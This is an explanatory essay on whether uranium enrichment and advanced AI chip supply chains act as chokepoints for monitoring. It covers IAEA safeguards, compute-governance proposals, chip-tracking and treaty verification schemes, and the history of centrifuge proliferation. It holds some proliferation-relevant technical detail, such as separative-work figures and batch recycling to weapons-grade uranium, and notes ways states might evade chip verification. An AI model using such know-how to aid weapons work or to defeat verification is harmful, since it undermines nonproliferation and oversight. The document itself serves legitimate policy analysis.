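# Chokepoints in dual-use technology: whether uranium enrichment and advanced chips are easier to monitor than diffuse technologies

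## How uranium is enriched, how AI chips are made, and what a chokepoint is

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. Nuclear technology is the standard example, because the uranium that fuels a power station can become the explosive in a bomb after more of the same processing. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer example. Governments have long tried to permit the civilian uses of such technologies while monitoring the dangerous ones, and have done this much better for some technologies than for others.

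One explanation for why some technologies are easier to monitor is that everyone who wants them has to go through a few identifiable plants or firms, so outsiders can watch those instead of everyone. Such a bottleneck is called a chokepoint. People who hold this view take uranium enrichment as their model and the supply chain for advanced AI chips as their main new case. They contrast both with biology, software and drones, where many people have the equipment and know-how. Critics reply that enrichment was never a firm bottleneck, or that chips are too different from uranium for the nuclear record to be much of a guide. The dispute depends on physical facts about how uranium is enriched and how chips are made.

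### From ore to enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction on its own. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want 90% or more.

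The steps before enrichment are ordinary heavy industry. Maden describes them in *A guide* to the nuclear fuel cycle for the trade outlet World Nuclear News. Companies dig up the ore or, more often now, dissolve the uranium underground and pump it out through wells. They then separate the uranium from the solution and dry it into uranium oxide powder, called yellowcake. More than a dozen countries produce uranium, with Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia supplying about two thirds of the total. Next, a conversion plant refines the yellowcake and turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. Only Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States have commercial conversion plants.

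The gas goes to an enrichment plant. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, the plant separates them by mass, which differs by little more than one percent. All plants now operating do this with gas centrifuges, which are tall, thin cylinders that spin inside vacuum casings. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist Holdren, gives their speed as 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands of them together in a cascade. The slightly enriched gas moves forward to the next machine and the slightly depleted gas moves back to the previous one. Adding machines in series raises the level of enrichment, and adding them in parallel raises the amount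 of product.

A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give two reasons. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush in under an hour. Each one also separates isotopes fairly well by the standards of the field, so even with first-generation machines the gas needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons levels. The operator of a fuel plant can therefore feed low-enriched uranium back into the same cascade and begin turning it into weapons-usable uranium within days, a method called batch recycling. Rearranging the pipes into a longer, narrower cascade takes more time at the start but is more efficient.

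Batch recycling makes it possible to produce weapons uranium without a purpose-built plant, though such a plant is certainly more efficient. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, states instead that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to produce it.

The separative work unit, or SWU, is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium's heavy atoms from its light ones. The number of SWU a job takes depends on the quantity of product and on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material (the feed), the product and the leftover waste (the tails). Each kilogram of uranium has a "value" of (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is its concentration of uranium-235. This value is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material becomes purer in either isotope. The separative work is the total value of the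 product and tails minus that of the feed.

Despite its name, a separative work unit (SWU) is not a unit of energy. Older plants, which enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. Modern centrifuges use about 50 according to the World Nuclear Association, or 100 to 150 according to Holdren.

Holdren's worked examples show that most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium falls in the early stages of enrichment, when the plant still has a great mass of material to process. Making one kilogram of 5% reactor fuel from natural uranium takes 7.29 SWU if the tails keep 0.3% uranium-235. Making one kilogram at 93%, the level designers are said to prefer for a bomb, takes 202 SWU. A state that already has 5% fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it and another 58 SWU to make the kilogram of bomb material. Producing that fuel took about 144 SWU, so 71% of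 the work was complete before the state did anything that looked military.

Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU), while enriching the 50 kilograms of 93% uranium in a simple gun-type bomb takes roughly 10,000. A plant just big enough to supply one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for about 15 such bombs a year, or about twice as many of the more efficient implosion type.

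Few companies sell uranium enrichment. The World Nuclear Association projected that world capacity in 2025 would be 62.9 million SWU a year, with over 99% held by four companies: Russia's Rosatom (27.1 million), the British, Dutch and German firm Urenco (17.9 million), China's CNNC (10 million) and France's Orano (7.5 million). Other countries also know how to enrich uranium. Japan and Brazil run modest plants for their own reactors, and India and Pakistan have small centrifuge programmes that export nothing. Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges before the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, and Holdren noted in May 2026 that the public does not know how many survived.

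The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, monitors nuclear facilities and material through a system of checks called safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes them as technical measures for verifying that a state is meeting its legal obligation not to misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. States accept these measures by signing an agreement with the agency. Each year the agency gathers what information it can about a state, compares it with the state's declarations, sends inspectors to check sites and nuclear material accounts, and draws a formal conclusion.

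In 2024 this work covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, by the IAEA's count. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and over 24,000 seals that inspectors verified. A seal is a tamper-evident closure on a container or piece of equipment.

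IAEA safeguards rest on what Wood and colleagues call "deterrence through timely detection." The IAEA does not itself physically stop anyone from building a bomb. Its inspectors try to notice misuse early enough for governments to step in, and a state that expects to be caught may decide not to try.

### From a chip design to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models in data centres. Its supply chain is longer than uranium's, and different companies, often in different countries, handle each step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into design, fabrication and testing, after which the chips go to data centres and developers use them to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, breaks manufacturing down into three inputs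 that every leading AI chip needs: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

Engineers first design the chip's circuits on computers, then send the factory what is essentially a set of files. Epoch AI identifies Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon as the four largest designers of AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to other companies, while Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI also lists seven designers it does not yet track, including Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. That makes at least eleven designers, though the top four are far ahead in volume.

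The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. A chip factory, or fab, builds many of them at once on a thin disc called a wafer, using light to print the circuit patterns layer by layer in a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the machines that produce and focus it took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report on export controls, names the Dutch firm ASML as the sole provider of the latest EUV machines for cutting-edge AI chips.

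ASML also has few customers. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, mentions TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography systems in 2025, but that includes older and simpler types, so it sold fewer than 300 EUV machines.

Fabs that can use this equipment to make leading AI chips are almost as rare. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. "Advanced" here means the generations of manufacturing that the industry labels 3 and 5 nanometres, though the labels no longer refer to the size of features on the chip.

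Most of this output is not for AI data centres. The four big AI chip designers took about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, and much of the rest went to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, which need the same fabs for other products. Someone trying to monitor AI by counting the wafers that leave a fab would therefore learn little about how many AI chips exist.

The other two inputs are much more specific to AI. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the logic die so that data can reach the processor quickly, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Three companies produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a single base. Leading AI chips rely on a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and TSMC controls essentially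 all of the capacity for it.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value. Epoch AI concludes that these two inputs, more than logic dies, limited how many AI chips the industry could produce that year. CoWoS capacity is growing quickly, though. Industry estimates that Epoch AI uses put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The suppliers may also change as Chinese companies try to replace the foreign ones at each of these steps.

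Finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips at one or a few sites, with fast networking between them, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. The supply chain widens again at this stage, because chips packaged by one company can go to many different owners. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that around 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, and companies have built many more since.

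The data centre produces a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Sastry and colleagues emphasise the difference between this file and the hardware behind it. A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can shut out other users, if necessary by unplugging it. Once a file is published, it can be on thousands of other computers by the next day, and nobody can recall it. The AI chain therefore begins with design files and ends with model weights, and only the stages in between have a physical location that an inspector could visit.

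### What makes a step a chokepoint

Laboratory biology has no chokepoint, because no single step is both necessary and rare. Technologies of this kind are called diffuse. Many companies sell incubators, freezers and bench centrifuges, and hospitals, universities and food manufacturers all buy them. A thermal cycler, which copies DNA, is useful both for paternity tests and for attempts to alter a virus. A fermenter that grows yeast can also grow a dangerous bacterium. Many of the organisms exist in nature, and much of the method is in textbooks. The nearest thing to a bottleneck is probably made-to-order DNA, which most laboratories buy from commercial suppliers, but benchtop machines that make it are also on sale. An inspector who found all of this equipment in one room would still know very little about what its owner intended. States have banned biological weapons by treaty, but the technology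 remains diffuse.

For monitoring, a chokepoint is a step that is necessary, rare and observable. Nobody can get the technology without it, few facilities or firms can perform it, and outsiders can find out that it is taking place and who is doing it.

Whether a step is necessary depends on the goal. Enrichment is necessary for a uranium bomb, but a state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms inside reactors. That route requires other large facilities, namely a reactor and a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. Similarly, Sastry and colleagues note that some people think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV lithography, though with a significant loss of efficiency. EUV is therefore necessary for making the best chips economically, but it may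 not be necessary for making a good AI chip.

Rarity is the easiest test to check, and the two chains differ most on it. Uranium mining fails. Enrichment passes if we count only commercial suppliers, but less clearly if we count every state that has built a working cascade. In the chip chain, ASML passes most clearly, followed by TSMC and the three memory makers. Large data centres barely pass now and will become less rare as more are built.

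How easily an activity can be observed often depends on access. Enrichment is very observable at plants that states have declared to the IAEA, where inspectors can install cameras and take samples. Whether anyone would notice a secret centrifuge plant is disputed. Chip design is hard to observe because it takes place on computers and leaves only files. Fabs and the largest data centres are much harder to hide than a design team because they are big industrial sites that use a lot of power.

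### Monitoring, verification and denial

Governments can use a chokepoint in more than one way, and writers on the subject often run the uses together.

Monitoring means watching who makes, holds and uses something, by any available means and with or without their agreement. Epoch AI, for example, uses financial filings, analyst reports and technical specifications to estimate how many AI chips each designer has produced. The estimates are rough and cover only company totals, so they do not reveal where any particular chip is. But they show that an outsider can learn a lot about a concentrated industry without visiting a factory.

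Verification is the narrower task of using monitoring to judge whether a party is keeping a stated commitment. Under IAEA safeguards, for example, a state promises to keep its nuclear material in peaceful use and declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. A satellite photograph can be used for monitoring whether or not the state has made a commitment, but it can be used for verification only if the state has made one.

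Denial means using a chokepoint to stop someone from getting a technology at all. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China and restricted exports of the equipment for making them. A government can deny chips this way without knowing where existing chips are, but it needs power over the suppliers. Allen and Goldston point out that the United States holds only some of the chokepoints. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control others, so American policy depends on what those governments are able and willing to restrict.

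Denying a country chips is different from monitoring the chips it gets, and evidence about the first is easily mistaken for evidence about the second. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly less powerful chips that the rule still allowed, and the United States did not restrict these until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used chips of this kind to train its R1 model, which did far better than financial analysts had expected of a Chinese firm. The sales were a failure of denial, or at least a gap in it, but they have little bearing on whether anyone could have counted the chips, which were legal goods from a known seller.

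Monitoring and denial can also work against each other. A country that can buy chips freely leaves records of its orders and deliveries, but one that other countries have cut off has a reason to buy through intermediaries and build its own supply chain. If it builds one, foreign suppliers will no longer have purchases to report. In the nuclear field, states have sometimes chosen monitoring without denial. Japan, for example, enriches uranium at its Rokkasho plant under IAEA inspection.

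## The case that a few physical bottlenecks make monitoring possible

Supporters of chokepoint monitoring want AI to be overseen roughly as Japan's Rokkasho nuclear site is, with the owner running the site for civilian purposes and outside inspectors checking for misuse. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest argument that this could work for AI. The 19 members of the group came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and they did not all endorse every claim in the paper.

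They list what a developer needs to build an AI model: data for the model to learn from, algorithms that tell the computer how to learn, skilled people, and computing power, or compute. They want governments to concentrate on compute because the most advanced models require it and because it is easier to monitor than the other three.

Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million. Chips improved much more slowly; the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips, since larger training runs had reliably produced better models.

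Governments could also regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect them to, but doubt that this would prevent the worst uses. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so someone who has stolen the file can run it in secret. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute practical to govern.

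Outsiders can detect computing when it is done on a large scale. Amazon, for example, announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each set of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The owner of such a site must get permits and a power connection, and the building can cover several football fields. However, an inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what happens inside it, and most large data centres do ordinary computing.

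Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep others from using it, as a cloud company does when it cuts off a customer. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can be measured because inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. Governments can therefore base rules on numerical thresholds. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for such a model would have cost at least $100 million, so no hobbyist or university laboratory would have crossed the threshold by accident. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field.

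The last property is a concentrated supply chain, in which a few firms perform the key steps and newcomers cannot quickly join them. ASML and TSMC are the main examples. AI chips are also a tiny part of the chip industry. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments could monitor these chips without monitoring phones and home computers.

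Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

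These ratings are judgements. Data is rated "medium" on two of the four, so the contrast is a little less sharp than summaries of the argument suggest, but only compute is rated "high" on all four.

Of the four properties, detectability and quantifiability help a government monitor chips, and excludability helps it deny someone access to them. Concentration helps with both, because a firm that makes every machine of a certain kind can report its sales or refuse to sell.

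### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the two supply chains. In one, ore becomes yellowcake and then low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the other, raw materials become chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Every step is slow, difficult and expensive. Each chain also has a numerical measure of quality, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

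This version of the analogy compares chips to yellowcake, a comparison that Sastry and colleagues themselves correct. Enrichment processes uranium, whereas training uses chips to process data. An AI chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

| Uranium | AI, first version | AI, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake (the material) | AI chips | Data |
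| Centrifuge (the machine) | No counterpart | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant (the site) | Data centre | Data centre |
| Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium (the product) | Less or more capable model | Less or more capable model |

The correction affects how much of the nuclear experience carries over to AI. IAEA inspectors mainly keep accounts of nuclear material. The counterparts of that material in AI are data, which is widely available, and trained models, which people can copy. Supporters of chip monitoring propose counting the machines instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a smaller nuclear precedent for this. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA was to continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spares.

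The chip supply chain looks easier to monitor than the nuclear one in one respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, coordinates controls on dual-use goods that a nuclear programme might need. Sastry and colleagues report that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps of the chip chain have just one. These figures count makers of equipment and materials, so the best comparison is with ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. They are little help in estimating how many countries can run an enrichment plant. The comparison also somewhat overstates how concentrated the chip chain is, because it uses the steps with the fewest companies, and many more companies design AI chips.

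In other respects, chips are harder to monitor than uranium. Border guards and inspectors have instruments that can detect and identify uranium by its radiation, which chips don't emit. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable AI model.

Supporters still find the nuclear record encouraging. Sastry and colleagues point to the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of any nuclear terrorism, and think the monitoring system is "likely" partly responsible. Baker notes that dozens of states have nuclear plants under full IAEA safeguards, which began about 50 years ago, and that no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from one of them. (A significant quantity is the IAEA's planning figure for the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a weapon.) This suggests that careful accounting at declared sites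 deters cheating at those sites, although several states cheated by building secret ones.

### What inspectors would do

Baker worked out how inspectors could account for AI chips, mostly by adapting methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. Baker intends this design to show that such a system could exist and does not recommend adopting it as it stands. The scheme assumes a treaty under which states declare all their cutting-edge AI chips, give each one a unique identifier, and keep those meant for data centres at approved sites.

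Monitoring would begin with the machines that make chips. States would declare where these machines are, and inspectors would track sales of new ones. At each advanced fab, instruments on the machines would record how much they produce, and inspectors would look for purchases of materials that did not match the declared output. They would also compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits for undeclared shipments.

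Few enough fabs make new cutting-edge AI chips for monitoring them to be practical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number at fewer than 20. They expect that also tracking critical equipment, such as EUV machines, would probably prevent anyone for years from making such chips in secret.

When chips leave the fab, Baker's inspectors would follow them by video to a data centre or warehouse. There they would choose identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. If a large number had gone missing, a fairly small sample would probably include one of them. The number of checks needed in each round is

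ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number missing and p is the chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 chips had disappeared from a register of one million, about 230 random checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of noticing.

Baker deliberately uses a much harder case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world. To have the same 90% chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would need about 58,000 checks a year if it involved 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 if it involved only 10,000. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine around 140,000 items a year in their inventories of nuclear plants. The work would be of a similar order to what states already pay for, though Baker warns that these figures are very approximate.

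Random checks can reveal that a registered chip is missing, but not that a chip was never registered, which is why much of the scheme takes place at the fab. For chips that evade these checks, Baker adds searches of declared data centres, satellite images, tracking of data-centre equipment sales, tips from informants, and short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against anyone who tries to gather many chips at a secret location. The layers would be most reliable if they failed independently, but a government with its own fabs and data centres might defeat several at once.

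Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They would still use intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites, but would not rely on this.

According to Scher and Thiergart's report, inspectors could monitor AI chips with existing technology, using visits, cameras and a register, although millions of chips already exist and nobody has kept a central record of them. Later, chips might report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each reply took would show roughly where the chip was. This would spare owners many visits, but a state that extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its position. Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough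 to resist a determined government were at least two years away.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned these ideas into treaty articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute's researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervises those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Readers who reject the ban can still learn from the monitoring it would require, because even a much milder agreement would raise many of the same practical problems.

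Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register it. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

This size was chosen to fit the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of chips just under this size could do a little training that ought to be supervised, but banned training would be impractical.

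Such a low limit covers groups of chips that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their treaty would therefore require finding groups of chips much smaller than those that stand out by their size and power use. To find these, they would use sales records, police powers and whistleblowers, which means relying on each government to search its own territory honestly. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres would avoid much of this problem.

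Monitoring of new chips would start at the factories that make the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly until the chips were in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from one TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

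The draft would allow people to keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would also need to tell whether chips were running those models or training new ones. One method is to allow only slow cable connections between groups of chips, because training by current methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to anything outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared jobs and check whether the results matched.

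The draft also uses these chokepoints to restrict access to AI chips. Members could generally buy chips from one another as long as the coalition tracked the sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason for countries to join and accept inspectors. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

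### Proposals from 2026

More recent work focuses on smaller steps and on what the hardware can do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check that exported chips are still where the buyer is supposed to keep them. An auditor could inspect a data centre by video, or direct an employee with a camera through the building. The exporting side could also ask a buyer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly passed them on could not comply. The paper calls the video methods relatively established and the return requests novel, and rates all three as fairly invasive. These methods can only detect violations, so a government would still have to respond. The paper also presents export checks as practice for a future treaty, which fits Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

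*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares methods of verifying and enforcing a limit on compute. (A GPU is the type of processor from which most AI chips developed.) The paper covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It assesses whether each method is technically feasible, but not whether companies and governments would accept it. In the nuclear case, acceptance was often the harder question. Baker recounts that early in the IAEA's history, states would have regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable breach of their sovereignty.

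A third survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), supports learning from nuclear and chemical inspections but warns that the nuclear system took decades to develop and still has significant gaps, while AI is improving too fast to allow a similar delay. Supporters of monitoring therefore conclude that work on the register and the inspection methods should start before any treaty requires them.

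### The argument in seven premises

The case for monitoring AI through its chips combines a claim about nuclear history with several claims about chips:

1. Few countries or firms can enrich uranium, and watching those that do has helped to keep nuclear weapons rare.
2. AI chips resemble enrichment in the respects that made enrichment possible to watch.
3. Nobody can build a leading AI model without a large number of AI chips.
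4. Only a few firms can make these chips, and nobody can create a rival supply chain quickly or in secret.
5. Inspectors can count chips at the factory, keep track of them afterwards and notice a large hidden stock.
6. The number of chips that a country or company has, together with some knowledge of how it uses them, is a good guide to how dangerous its AI could become.
7. States will give inspectors the access they need.

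If all seven are true, governments can verify promises about large-scale AI by watching a limited number of firms and sites.

Critics who say that enrichment was never a firm chokepoint deny the first premise. Kemp argues from the history of centrifuge programmes that many states could build the machines without much foreign help. Critics who think nuclear experience is a poor guide to AI deny the second premise, and often the sixth, because they doubt that hardware is as informative about an AI programme as enrichment is about a nuclear one. The objections to the remaining premises are more specific: that developers will need fewer chips, that China will build its own supply chain, that smugglers will hide chips, or that governments will refuse inspections.

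The third to seventh premises could be true even if the first two were false. Someone who thinks the nuclear comparison is worthless can still believe that inspectors could count AI chips. But without that comparison, supporters would lose their best evidence that a system of this size can work for decades, and would have to rely on proposals that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

Denial also depends more on the fourth premise than monitoring does. If China made all its own advanced chips, the United States could no longer cut off its supply. Inspectors could still count the chips if China let them into its fabs, although they would have more fabs to watch.

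## The case that enrichment was never a firm chokepoint

The argument for monitoring AI through its chips begins with the premise that few countries or firms can enrich uranium. Kemp (2014) rejects this premise in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the US State Department, argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge plant without foreign help and without buying anything that exporters control. Four companies hold over 99% of the world's enrichment capacity and dominate the sale of reactor fuel, but if he is right, their market share reveals little about who could make material for a bomb. A weapons programme needs far less enrichment than a fuel company sells, and it doesn't have to compete on price.

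Kemp accepts that enrichment used to be a bottleneck. The dispute is about when it stopped being one, and whether export controls have achieved much since.

### From Oak Ridge to the centrifuge

Gaseous diffusion, the older way of enriching uranium, needed enormous plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At its wartime peak, about 12,000 people worked there under a single 44-acre roof. By 1945 the plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Few governments could have afforded such a plant, and it would have been hard to mistake for an ordinary factory.

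The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had also tried centrifuges, but they kept breaking down, and its director chose diffusion as the more expensive but safer option. The Soviet Union continued working on centrifuges after the war, using captured German and Austrian specialists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, helped develop a reliable machine that was much simpler than any in the West. After the Soviets released him in 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington to describe his work, and then to the University of Virginia to repeat it.

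The results worried the commission, as the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) make clear. One official wrote in 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. Analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor, put the power needs of a small centrifuge plant at four megawatts, against hundreds or perhaps thousands for diffusion. They also estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build a small plant and enrich enough uranium for a weapon:

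| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | About 9 years, with some imports | About 7 years, with some imports |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Pakistan | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

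Union Carbide also built gas centrifuges itself. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every part and had run a working cascade. This was a test installation, much smaller than a weapons plant, and the team could draw on Zippe's results and on American industry. Even so, it showed that building and running centrifuges no longer required a complex on the scale of Oak Ridge.

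Kemp estimated that by 2014 a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and possibly cost as little as $20 million.

The United States meanwhile tried to keep centrifuges from spreading. In 1954 its occupation authorities in West Germany refused to let Brazil buy some from a German firm, according to the National Security Archive, but Brazil bought several a few years later. Washington then asked the West Germans and the Dutch to keep their research secret. They agreed informally, but the Germans strongly opposed a formal commitment. There was little reason to expect secrecy to work for long. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building atomic bombs.

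### The history of twenty countries

Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. He compared these histories with the technical requirements of a centrifuge and with declassified American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

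Fourteen of the countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the study. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, draws on the same study but counts 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities without outside help, and adds that several of the others could have done the same. These efforts could be small. Australia's began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

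These histories are good evidence that a small team can make a centrifuge, but weaker evidence about how many countries could make a bomb this way. Some of the 14, such as Italy and Sweden, were already industrial countries, and a weapons plant needs a large number of working centrifuges running together for months. Kemp nevertheless concludes that many or most developing countries could do what the 14 did. In 1964, by contrast, Union Carbide's analysts thought that Egypt and Pakistan could not develop centrifuges alone. Kemp answers that the technology needed for a bomb has not changed since then, while ordinary workshops and engineers have improved almost everywhere.

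Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of how their governments and bureaucracies worked. Such failings limit who gets a bomb, but outsiders can't inspect or control them as they can a factory.

Kemp would keep export controls because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, obstruct other routes to a bomb, and add to the troubles of badly run programmes. But he objects to relying on them, since they can't keep a competent state from building simple centrifuges. He wants governments to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, by easing the threats they face and making the weapons a source of shame rather than status.

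### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Khan copied Urenco's centrifuge blueprints and took them home. Pakistan then bought the equipment it needed, much of it dual-use, from foreign suppliers and built a secret plant at Kahuta that produced the uranium for its first bomb. The United States and its allies tried to obstruct the programme, but half-heartedly, because they had other priorities in the Cold War.

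Wood and colleagues write that Khan later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya on the black market. Iraq refused to buy because it suspected a trap. North Korea also obtained the technology. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Khan confessed in February 2004.

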